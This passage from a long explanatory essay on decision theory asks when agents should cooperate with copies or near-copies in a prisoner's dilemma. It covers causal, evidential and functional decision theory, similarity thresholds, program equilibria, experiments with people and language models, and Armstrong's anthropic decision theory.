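Alice would like them both to run that procedure, since she would get 5. Bob would prefer the reverse. But if Alice thinks "I am in the red room, so I will exploit Bob", Bob will think "I am in the blue room, so I will exploit Alice", and they will both defect. The colours lead to different moves only if the shared procedure treats red and blue differently, and the payoffs provide no reason for it to do so. An evidential agent who is confident of this can still treat her own move as strong evidence of his, but she now has to judge how their minds work because logic alone is no longer enough.

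The colours cause more trouble for functional decision theory. In Yudkowsky and Soares's main formula, an agent imagines changing the procedure's output for the observations it has actually made. Alice would imagine changing the output for "red", but Bob's move depends on the output for "blue", so someone has to specify whether changing the first output would change the second. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent picks a complete plan, as in UDT1.1.

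| Plan | Red room gets | Blue room gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Red defects, blue cooperates | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Red cooperates, blue defects | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Alice ranks the plans by what she would get in the red room, she ranks the second highest, while Bob, judging by his own room, ranks the third highest. They agree on mutual cooperation only if each ranks the plans by their average payoff across the rooms, as an agent would before learning which room it is in. So copies who know which one they are can still cooperate, but an argument for cooperation based on ranking plans must also include a reason for them to set that knowledge aside.

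### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to the way a functional agent reasons about a move it won't make. A deterministic procedure has only one possible output for a given input. If Alice's procedure outputs "cooperate", then the statement that it outputs "defect" is false in the same way as 6288 + 1048 = 7337. To find out what defecting is worth, she has to suppose that this falsehood is true and work out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide a method for doing this.

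Schwarz explains why a method may be hard to find. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If Alice falsely supposes that her procedure outputs "defect", it follows that Bob defects, but also that Bob cooperates and that both receive a billion. Her probabilities will also be incoherent, because she will presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that her supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares want to base their theory on a theorem by James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, but Schwarz doubts that the theorem applies if the probabilities are incoherent. He also asks whether the procedure's answers to other problems change under the supposition. If they do, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other situation.

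Yudkowsky and Soares admit that determining what depends on a procedure's output is perhaps their theory's largest open problem, but they regard it as technical. They point out that mathematicians often reason about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be false, and that people have some idea how others' predictions of them would change if they acted differently. This is a fair reply for an agent who hasn't yet worked out its own output, but it is less helpful once the agent knows the output and still has to say what the alternative would have been worth.

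Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who defects", which is false but not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which an agent imagines having a different procedure. They object that the agent would then also have to imagine that everyone who predicts it predicts the new procedure. Alice would have to imagine Bob's procedure changing along with her own, so she would still need a rule for deciding which other agents change with her.

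For an exact copy, this rule is easy to state by hand, because both moves come from one output and change when it does. The missing method matters much more for agents who merely resemble each other. The case for cooperating with an exact copy also doesn't depend on functional decision theory. An evidential agent only has to suppose that she defects, which she hasn't yet ruled out, and she can do so without supposing anything she knows to be mathematically false.

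### Why ain'cha rich?

Copies who cooperate get 3 each, and copies who defect get 1 each. Supporters of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem make the same kind of comparison in the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against causal decision theory, which points out that one-boxers tend to end up with more money than two-boxers.

Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that he never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people and the opaque box was already empty when he chose. A causal theorist can say the same about Alice. If she and Bob both defect, she gets 1, but she would have got 0 by cooperating. If they both cooperate, she gets 3, but she would have got 5 by defecting. Cooperators do well because they face other cooperators.

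Philosophers have since tried to determine which comparison is fair. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He then describes a new problem in which, he argues, evidential theorists are the ones who have to explain why they aren't rich. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, imagines a debate between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Erica judges a choice by how rich someone would become by making it repeatedly. Chloe objects that this compares people who had different opportunities, and Erica challenges her to name a fair comparison.

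Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be rigged. A predictor might reward only people who choose the alphabetically first option, and their success wouldn't make this a good way to decide. But they think Newcomb's predictor is fair, because she responds to what people will do, not to how they reach the decision. The charge of rigging seems even weaker in the twin case, where nobody rewards irrationality. Alice has a poor opportunity only because Bob defects, and he defects because of the same reasoning she uses.

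Even so, functional agents may not always do better. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz concludes that the theory recommends having children. A causal agent in his position would have none and lead a happier life.

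Lewis admitted that his reply wouldn't change anyone's mind. He had hoped to show that a good predictor can enrich irrational people whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor who promises a million to anyone who makes a choice that is irrational by evidential standards. But a convincing promise makes that choice rational by those standards, so the story contradicts itself. An evidential theorist can therefore deny that irrational choices ever bring riches that the chooser expects, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

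### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, devised a case that is harder for causal decision theory. Alice is sure that the world is deterministic, and she must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

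Alice can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false, so a causal agent takes Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all of this before she chooses, and the case involves no predictor.

A causal theorist can still defend taking Bet 1. If Alice takes it, the past was always such that she would lose, and Bet 2 would have lost her $10. This reply is consistent with Lewis's answer about the million, but it means knowingly taking a certain loss when the other bet was certain to win.

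Other causal theorists say Alice should ignore combinations that can't occur, such as taking Bet 1 when P is true. She then compares losing $1 with winning $1 and takes Bet 2. But if Alice and Bob are deterministic and certain to match, outcomes where only one of them cooperates can't occur either, so this answer seems to commit the causal theorist to cooperating with an exact copy. The theorist could reply that P excludes Bet 1 by its meaning, while Bob's being a perfect copy is a fact about Bob that Alice can suppose to be false. That difference is real, but Alice is equally certain in both cases that the combination won't occur, so the theorist still has to explain why the difference should affect her choice.

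A causal theorist might also argue that someone who is certain the past determines her act cannot regard both bets as open to her. In that case Alice and Bob, if they know they are deterministic, have no open choice either, and advising them to defect makes no sense.

Ahmed's case makes defecting against an exact copy harder to defend, because the most attractive ways of avoiding the sure loss also undermine the dominance argument. It doesn't prove that Alice should cooperate, since a causal theorist who accepts the loss is still consistent.

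### Cooperating out of self-interest

If the symmetry argument works, Alice cooperates because she wants 3 for herself instead of 1, and Bob's 3 is a side effect. If she instead faced a stranger who was certain to cooperate whatever she was like, she would defect and take the 5, whether she followed causal, evidential or functional decision theory. She would also defect against a stranger who was certain to defect.

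An agent who valued the total would cooperate with both strangers. Schwarz recommends this concern for the total as another way to get copies to cooperate. In his example, Twinky and her clone each serve one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If Twinky is a selfish causal agent, she confesses. If she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she counts two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case. Silence is then better if her clone stays silent and no worse if her clone confesses, so even a causal agent has no reason to confess.

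Schwarz would rather build a causal agent who cares about others than a selfish functional one. But changing what Twinky wants doesn't settle what she should do if she cares only about her own sentence. It may also be hard to judge her case without being influenced by concern for the clone. Neal remarks that the usual assumptions about the prisoner's dilemma exclude most people's actual motives, and most people would feel something for an exact copy of themselves in the next cell.

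## How similar must the other agent be?

Few agents will meet an exact copy of themselves. Suppose Bob is a near-copy of Alice and makes the same move as she does with probability *p*, whichever move she makes. A selfish causal agent defects however high *p* is, but an evidential agent cooperates if *p* is above a threshold that depends on the payoffs.

### The similarity threshold

Let *R* be what each player gets if both cooperate, *P* what each gets if both defect, *T* what a lone defector gets and *S* what a lone cooperator gets. In the standard table, *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *T* = 5 and *S* = 0.

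If Alice cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability *p*, so she expects *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*. If she defects, Bob defects with probability *p*, so she expects *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T*. Cooperating is better when

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T*.

Collecting terms gives *p*(*R* − *P*) > (1 − *p*)(*T* − *S*), and therefore

*p* > (*T* − *S*) / ((*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 5/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 0.71.

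| Chance that Bob matches Alice | Alice expects from cooperating | Alice expects from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold is above ½ in every prisoner's dilemma, because *T* − *S* is always larger than *R* − *P*. Lewis's version has a threshold of 0.5005, since the thousand dollars each prisoner gains by defecting is small compared with the million. If mutual cooperation paid 1.5 instead of 3 in the standard table, the threshold would rise to about 0.91.

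### When one move is better evidence than the other

Bob may be more likely to match Alice if she makes one move than if she makes the other. Let *a* be the probability that he matches her if she cooperates, and *b* the probability that he matches her if she defects. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 3*a* and defecting is worth *b* + 5(1 − *b*), so she should cooperate, by evidential reasoning, if

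3*a* + 4*b* > 5.

If Bob is certain to defect when she does, *a* only has to be above 1/3. If he is certain to cooperate when she does, *b* has to be above 1/2.

A high rate of agreement is not enough to make cooperation the better choice. Suppose nine people in ten defect, each deciding independently. Two strangers from this population make the same move 82% of the time, which is above 5/7. But a stranger cooperates with probability 0.1 whatever Alice does, so *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9. She expects 0.3 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. Whenever the two moves are independent, *b* equals 1 − *a*, so the left side of the condition is 4 − *a*, which is always less than the required 5, and defecting has the higher expected payoff.

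It can be clearer to separate matches that come from shared reasoning from those that happen by coincidence. Suppose that Bob reasons exactly as Alice does with probability *s*, and otherwise decides independently. If he would otherwise defect, she should cooperate when *s* is above 1/3. If he would otherwise cooperate, *s* has to be above 1/2, because she then gives up more chances to exploit him. If he would otherwise toss a coin, the threshold is 3/7, because the coin makes him match her in half of the remaining cases and the total probability of a match is again 5/7. So whether "Bob is 45% similar to you" is a good reason to cooperate depends on what he does when he decides independently.

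### Near-copies in functional decision theory

Functional decision theory has no agreed answer for near-copies, because Alice first has to decide whether Bob runs the same procedure as she does. If his code differs from hers only by a line that prints the date, and that counts as a different procedure, she should treat his move as fixed and defect, which seems absurd. But she can't solve this by comparing the text of the two programs and allowing small differences. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result, and changing one word can make a program defect where the original cooperates.

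Alice might use her probability that Bob runs her procedure as *s*. That works if he runs either her procedure or an unrelated one, but a near-copy may share most of her reasoning and weigh one consideration differently. She then has to work out what his procedure would output if hers gave a different output, and Schwarz's objection about supposing mathematical falsehoods is stronger here than it was for exact copies.

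An evidential agent needs only the probability that Bob will match each move she might make. She could estimate it from how often agents like Bob have matched agents like her who made that move. But philosophers have mostly concentrated on exact copies. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) found only informal discussions of whether to cooperate with agents who aren't exact copies.

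### Equilibria for linked choices

A dependency equilibrium, as Wolfgang Spohn defines it, is a set of probabilities for the possible pairs of moves, such that every move a player might make has the highest expected payoff when the player treats it as evidence about the other's move. In a Nash equilibrium, each player instead treats the other's move as fixed.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob both cooperate with probability 5/14, both defect with probability 5/14, and each defect alone with probability 1/7. If Alice cooperates, the chance that Bob does too is 5/7, so her expected payoff is 15/7. Her expected payoff is also 15/7 if she defects. Neither move is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

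Mutual cooperation with certainty is a dependency equilibrium if each player thinks that defecting would be a sign of the other's defection. So is mutual defection with certainty, if each thinks the other would defect anyway. Spohn handles moves with zero probability by giving every move a tiny probability and letting it shrink toward zero. The concept shows which patterns of choice are consistent with which beliefs, but it doesn't determine how similar two particular agents are.

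Spohn thought choosing in this way is rational. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the economists Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami proposed their closely related evidential equilibria in 2015 to describe real people. In their theory, each player treats her own choice as a sign of what like-minded players will do, and chooses the best action given that belief. Two people who wrongly think they are alike may both cooperate and so benefit from the mistake.

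Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium that represents similarity with a single number, *s*. All players start with the same strategy. A player who considers switching assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability *s* and otherwise stay put. The strategy is an equilibrium if, on that assumption, no player expects to gain by switching. At *s* = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at *s* = 1 it is the best strategy that all the players could share.

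In between, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, each earns that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2.

- **Both charge 5.** A seller who drops to 4 expects 4*s* + 6(1 − *s*) = 6 − 2*s*. This is no better than 5 only if *s* is at least 1/2.
- **Both charge 2.** A seller who jumps to 5 expects 5*s*, because it earns nothing if the other stays at 2. This is no better than 2 only if *s* is at most 2/5.

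Preventing undercutting at prices of 3 and 4 also requires *s* to be at least 1/2. So when *s* is between 2/5 and 1/2, the sellers are similar enough to leave the low price together but not to stay at a higher one.

### Programs that read each other

Software agents could check how they are linked by reading each other's code. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program to play for them. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two copies of the copy-testing program mentioned earlier form a program equilibrium, but that program can't cooperate with a near-copy.

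A program can tolerate differences in its opponent by simulating it and copying its move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program, εGroundedFairBot, that avoids this problem by cooperating outright 1% of the time and simulating its opponent the other 99%. When it meets another program of the same kind, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, every level above copies that move, and both programs cooperate. A program that always defects against εGroundedFairBot averages 1.04, because it gets 5 in 1% of games and 1 in the rest. Its owner would have got 3 by submitting εGroundedFairBot instead.

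Programs can also use proofs to cooperate. Suppose each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Both can still cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. Let J be the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. If J has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and J is true.
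2. The programs' system of mathematics can prove step 1, which amounts to "if J has a proof, then J is true".
3. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. So J has a proof, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Unlike in the simple copy test, the programs don't need to have the same code, or even the same programming language, as long as each can reason about the other. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues developed this approach in 2014, and Andrew Critch later extended it to programs with limited time to search.

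A causal decision theorist has no objection to any of these programs, because Alice's choice of program causally affects the move made by Bob's program, which reads hers and responds to it. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this analysis replaces the question of how the agents should reason with that of which agents their owners should submit. Alice can't use it to decide whether to cooperate if neither she nor Bob can read the other's code.

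### Seeing only a measure of likeness

Reading another agent's code is often impossible, especially if the agent is a neural network with billions of parameters. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore studied players whose programs receive only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two programs are.

In the simplest example, a lone defector gets 4 and the other payoffs are the standard ones. Each player submits a threshold, and their program cooperates if the difference it receives is no greater than that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate.

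Suppose Alice lowers her threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. Her program now cooperates 80% of the time. But the gap has grown to 0.1, so Bob's program cooperates only 90% of the time, and Alice's expected payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to set their thresholds to 1.

The result depends on how much a lone defector gets. If that payoff is the standard 5 instead of 4, lowering the threshold to 0.9 raises Alice's expected payoff to 3.08, so full cooperation is no longer stable. The highest threshold that both players can keep is 2/3. Each program then cooperates two-thirds of the time, and each player gets about 2.56.

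Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of how different the players are, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee against a hostile opponent, including some very unequal outcomes. But if the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for copies and meets some other conditions, the best equilibria in games like the prisoner's dilemma give both players the same payoff.

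They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. In their more complex prisoner's dilemma, players could cooperate to any degree, and each received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. Networks that started from random settings and took turns improving against each other ended up close to mutual defection in all 26 runs. A network gains nothing by cooperating with a similar opponent unless that opponent already responds to similarity.

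In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. It learned to cooperate at low differences and defect at high ones. When these networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all the runs was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at the start of this stage, but some of that cooperation disappeared as each one trained to raise its own payoff.

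As with programs that read each other, the link is causal. Alice's choice of threshold changes the number that Bob's program sees.

### An agent that predicts itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by researchers at Google and several universities, describes how an agent might learn from experience how similar it is to other agents, without seeing a similarity score or reading any code.

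In the usual theory of an ideal learning agent, the agent assigns probabilities to different accounts of its environment, none of which includes the agent's own way of choosing. An embedded agent instead assigns probabilities to whole "universes", each of which describes both the environment and the agent's own behaviour. It therefore has to predict its own actions as well as its observations.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Alice considers four kinds of universe before playing Bob:

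| Universe | Probability | Probability if Alice cooperates | Probability if Alice defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only Alice cooperates | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only Bob cooperates | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

When she considers cooperating, she rules out the universes in which she defects, and Bob also cooperates in most of those that remain. Here *p* = 0.8, so her expected payoff is 2.4 if she cooperates and 1.8 if she defects. She is uncertain which procedure she runs, so she never has to suppose that a known procedure gives an output it doesn't give.

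The agent's initial probabilities favour universes with short descriptions. A universe containing two similar agents is easier to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the first agent's description can be reused for the second. The researchers proved that an agent with such probabilities always treats its own behaviour as at least slightly informative about the rest of the universe. This alone isn't a reason to cooperate, because a slight link may leave *p* far below 5/7.

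The agent then learns from what it sees. If it gave the true universe some probability at the start, its predictions become accurate, and it ends up close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to others'. The word "subjective" matters because an agent that always cooperates never finds out how its partner would have responded to defection, so it may keep overestimating the link.

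### Experiments with people

Hofstadter's 1983 letter to twenty friends was an early informal test. Six cooperated and would have earned $15 each, while the fourteen who defected would have earned $43 each. Two friends picked at random would have made the same move about 56% of the time.

The result doesn't show whether the friends' reasoning was linked. In any single group, each cooperator has one fewer cooperator among the other players than each defector does, so cooperating always appears to go with slightly less cooperation from the others. To detect a link, an experimenter would need to check across many pairs or groups whether partners' choices match more often than chance predicts. The letter mainly tested whether clever people would think of the symmetry argument and accept it, and most didn't.

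The psychologist Ilan Fischer, of the University of Haifa, based a theory of human cooperation on the threshold derived above. He proposed that people estimate how likely the other player is to choose as they do, and cooperate if the estimate is above the game's threshold. The estimate is subjective, so two players may disagree about how similar they are. In an experiment with 215 undergraduates, he varied both the payoffs and how similar the players felt to each other. The percentages are the shares of players who cooperated.

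| | Low perceived similarity | High perceived similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Game with threshold 0.63** | 33% | 59% |
| **Game with threshold 0.8** | 25% | 34% |

Both effects go in the direction that Fischer predicted, and similarity mattered more when the threshold was lower. But people may also care more about someone who seems similar to them. Kundu and colleagues cite a study by Jerry Burger and others in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday, although a shared birthday is little evidence that the stranger thinks like them. A player who cares more about the other's payoff has a reason to cooperate even if the two players' choices are unrelated, and this reason is also stronger when the temptation to defect is smaller. The experiment shows that perceived similarity increases cooperation, but not that the students used their own choices as evidence about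 the other player's.

Twins are the nearest human equivalent to copies. In a 1999 study, the psychologists Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger found that identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Identical twins probably think more alike, so correlated reasoning would explain this, but so would kinship. Biologists expect animals to help relatives in proportion to the genes they share. If an identical twin values the other's payoff as much as their own, they do better in the standard game by cooperating, whatever the other does. If a fraternal twin values the other's payoff half as much as their own, they get 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 by cooperating with a cooperator and 5 by defecting, so they should defect if they expect cooperation. Even causal reasoners with these values would then produce the study's pattern. The twins in the study also played repeatedly,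 so they could reward each other for cooperating, which is impossible in a one-shot game.

### Experiments with language models

These explanations are easier to separate in language models, because researchers can run many copies of a model and control what each copy believes about its partner. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models nearly always defect in one-shot dilemmas when they have no information about similarity.

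Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves. The second statement was false in their first two studies, which paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. In each of the game's 20 rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so players got back only 0.8 points of each point they contributed.

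If the other player matches every contribution, however, each point returns 1.6 points. A model that reasoned from its similarity to its partner should therefore contribute more, or at least no less, when it believes it is playing itself. When both players had instructions to maximise their own payoff, they contributed about 2.0 to 3.3 points more on average. But when both had instructions to put collective welfare first, they contributed about 0.4 to 2.8 points less, which is hard to explain by correlated reasoning.

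The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on the repeated reminders about whom it was playing, and seemed to read them as hints. Long and Teplica then ran a second study that rephrased the instructions, dropped the reminders and no longer asked for reasoning. Nearly all the differences shrank to less than one point, and several reversed. These studies show that a partner's name can change a model's behaviour, but much of the change seems to come from framing.

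Comparing a copy with an equally predictable stranger can show whether models cooperate because of kinship or because their choices are correlated. Za, Panos and Čuhel made this comparison in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, as part of a study of seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were linked to theirs as with a linked copy of themselves. Their apparent favouritism towards their own kind came from an inference about how the partner would choose.

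Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and told each to maximise its own points. They also told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage. They tried every multiple of 10% from 0 to 100, with ten samples for each.

Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. In one explanation, it reasoned, as a causal decision theorist would, that since both players think alike, both will see that defecting is dominant. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70%, at a score of 80%, and fell to zero at the highest scores. The older GPT-4o chose largely at random.

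The six models' behaviour roughly fits the evidential calculation. For these payoffs, the formula at the start favours cooperating only when *p* is above 0.75. But the models that calculated mostly treated the score as *s*, the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Under that assumption, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *s* is above 0.5. When Kundu and colleagues raised the rewards for cooperation, which lowered this threshold to 0.2 or 0.1, three of the models began cooperating almost every time at scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold unchanged, made no real difference to the models' choices.

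The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. The models nearly always mentioned maximising their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players, and at high scores up to 96% of their explanations used superrational arguments. Long and Teplica note that such explanations don't always reflect what produced a decision, but here the explanations are consistent with how the models responded to the payoffs. Together, these results are the best evidence so far that some agents cooperate because they treat their own choice as evidence of what the other agent will choose.

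Even so, some of the cooperation was a response to the word "similar". When the researchers presented the same scores as percentages of difference, Gemma 4 cooperated only at 0% different, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never cooperated. When they said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have nothing to do with how an agent decides, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised the scores as noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

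Real similarity scores could be just as misleading. Kundu and colleagues compared five of the models on questions about personality, moral dilemmas and Newcomb-like problems, and found them 62% to 99% similar. But one of the five, GPT-5.4 mini, defects whatever the score. A model that cooperates with it because they give the same answers about moral dilemmas will get nothing. The score measures agreement, as the 82% did for the strangers, and doesn't show whether the other agent's move in this game depends on the same reasoning, which is what matters.

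Agents might avoid this mistake by judging similarity from how others have behaved in games. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents that plan ahead settle consistently into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, which they attribute to the self-predicting reasoning described above. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents inferred their similarity either from their full history with each other or from how each had played against the same third parties. In the first case, an agent may also cooperate because it expects its partner to punish defection later, so the second case better tests whether similarity alone is enough.

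## Does a commitment made before copying secure cooperation?

Alice and Bob were a single person until this morning. Suppose that this person, the original, knew she was about to become two clones who would play the standard prisoner's dilemma against each other. She thought she was equally likely to end up as either, so she had a selfish reason to care about both. If she could fix their moves in advance, these were her options:

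| What the original arranges | What the clones get | What she expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 3 |
| One cooperates and the other defects | 0 and 5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 1 |

A person about to be cloned should make both clones cooperate. Even a causal decision theorist agrees, because any change the person makes to her mind before the split will be present in both clones and will cause both moves.

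The same theorist tells Alice to defect in the afternoon, because by then she can affect only her own move and defection dominates as before. A vow that Bob can't see only commits her to cooperating ahead of time, so it is dominated too.

The equal chance of waking up as either clone matters too. Suppose the original could treat the clones differently and thought she would wake up as Alice with probability *q*. Binding only Bob to cooperate would be worth 5*q* to her. If *q* is above 0.6, that is more than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation, so she would leave Alice free to exploit Bob.

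A copying error can also leave only one clone committed. If the commitment doesn't carry over to Bob, he defects and gets 5, and Alice gets nothing. The original would still have preferred this to no commitment, since the clones average 2.5 instead of 1, but that depends on the payoffs. In the dilemma where a lone defector gets 10 and mutual defectors get 6 each, a commitment that reaches only one clone yields an average of 5, less than the 6 each would get without it.

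After the split, each clone can still make a commitment that depends on the other's. Suppose a bank offers each of them a contract under which a signer must cooperate if the other signs too, and is otherwise free to choose. If Bob signs, Alice gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If he doesn't sign, she defects and gets 1 whether or not she signs. Signing never leaves her worse off, so a causal agent can sign. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, describes a similar game in which players can revise their announced moves in response to each other until neither wants to change, and a referee then carries the moves out. Even ordinary maximisers do better by cooperating in that game. But the bank and the referee each provide a connection between the two rooms, which the clones in the original problem lack.

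### The price of a coupon

Armstrong based his anthropic decision theory on what an agent would commit its copies to do. The name refers to anthropic reasoning, which starts from the fact that one exists. His main example adds a bet to the Sleeping Beauty problem, where one copy wakes if a fair coin lands heads and two wake if it lands tails. Each copy who wakes can pay *x* pounds for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads.

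Philosophers disagree about whether a copy who wakes should think that tails has a probability of 1/2 or of 2/3. (Two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.) They also disagree about whether she should treat the other copy's purchase as going along with her own. For copies who serve a common cause, such as a charity that receives all their winnings, the highest price worth paying depends on both questions:

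| | Tails has probability 1/2 | Tails has probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **She counts only her own coupon** | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| **She counts both copies' coupons** | £2/3 | £4/5 |

Causal reasoning leads to the top row and evidential reasoning to the bottom one. The price of £2/3 appears twice, so, as Armstrong points out, we can't infer her probabilities or her decision theory from her bets. The price of £4/5 is too high, because she would then buy at 75 pence. That policy loses 75 pence after heads and makes 50 pence after tails, so the charity loses 12.5 pence on average.

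Armstrong avoids both disputes by going back to before the coin toss, when everyone agrees that tails has a probability of 1/2 and one person can decide for all the copies. If they buy at price *x*, the charity can expect

½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive if *x* is below 2/3. She should therefore commit her copies to buy at any price up to £2/3.

An average utilitarian who cares only about the copies gets a different answer, because two winners raise the average no more than one would. Buying is then worth

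½(1 − *x*) + ½(−*x*) = ½ − *x*,

so the top price is £1/2. If she also counts Ω other people, buying pays when 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + Ω) is greater than *x*/(1 + Ω). With ten other people, the top price is about 65 pence, and it approaches £2/3 as their number grows. Her price changes because she is averaging over more people, not because she has learned anything about the coin.

### From commitment to principle

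The step from "she would want her copies to buy" to "her copies will buy" requires a principle that Armstrong calls anthropic diachronic consistency. Under this principle, an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future copy doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences. Armstrong lists several ways to commit, including putting money in escrow, making a public promise, rewriting one's own code, and simply making the effort to be a consistent person.

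The principle makes an exception for different preferences, so it does not cover selfish copies such as Alice and Bob, as Armstrong notes. The original wanted each clone to get 3, but Alice now wants 5 for herself. The original therefore cannot rely on the principle to ensure that a resolution will hold, and she would be wise to use a commitment device.

Armstrong then considers a version of the problem in which a machine creates the copies after the coin toss, so they have no original who could have committed them beforehand. He argues that this makes no difference if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. Suppose a copy who did have an original wakes with no memory of her past, and someone offers to sell her those memories back just long enough for her to decide about the coupon. Armstrong thinks she shouldn't pay, because nothing in her past would affect the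 decision. If her past doesn't matter, it shouldn't matter whether she had one, so the copies from the machine should also buy the coupon at up to £2/3.

This is persuasive for copies who serve a common cause, because the policy is also best by their own values. A causal theorist can still object that a commitment nobody made has no effects. A copy who thinks tails has a probability of 1/2 and counts only her own coupon would refuse to buy at 60 pence, and no earlier commitment prevents her from refusing.

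For selfish copies, Armstrong needs the further principle that agents should make the same decisions in two situations if the possible combinations of linked decisions, and what each agent gets from them, are the same. He admits that a causal theorist could see this as evidential decision theory in disguise. He replies that any agent, including a causal one, would want others and its own future copies to behave this way, so selfish agents can regard the principle as a deal that benefits them all. But a selfish causal agent gains from the others keeping the deal, not from keeping it itself, so it has the same reason to break it as Alice has to defect.

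### Beliefs that make themselves true

Armstrong extended his theory to agents who aren't identical by imagining a mystical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. An agent who reasons causally has no reason to accept the brand once it can't affect the others' choices. But a common ancestor of the agents would want all of them to have it.

No such brand exists, but Armstrong thinks a certain kind of belief could do the same work. He calls any restriction on the pairs of decisions that two agents might reach a linking. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma:

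- **"We will make the same move."** If both believe this, each compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. They make the same move, so the belief is true.
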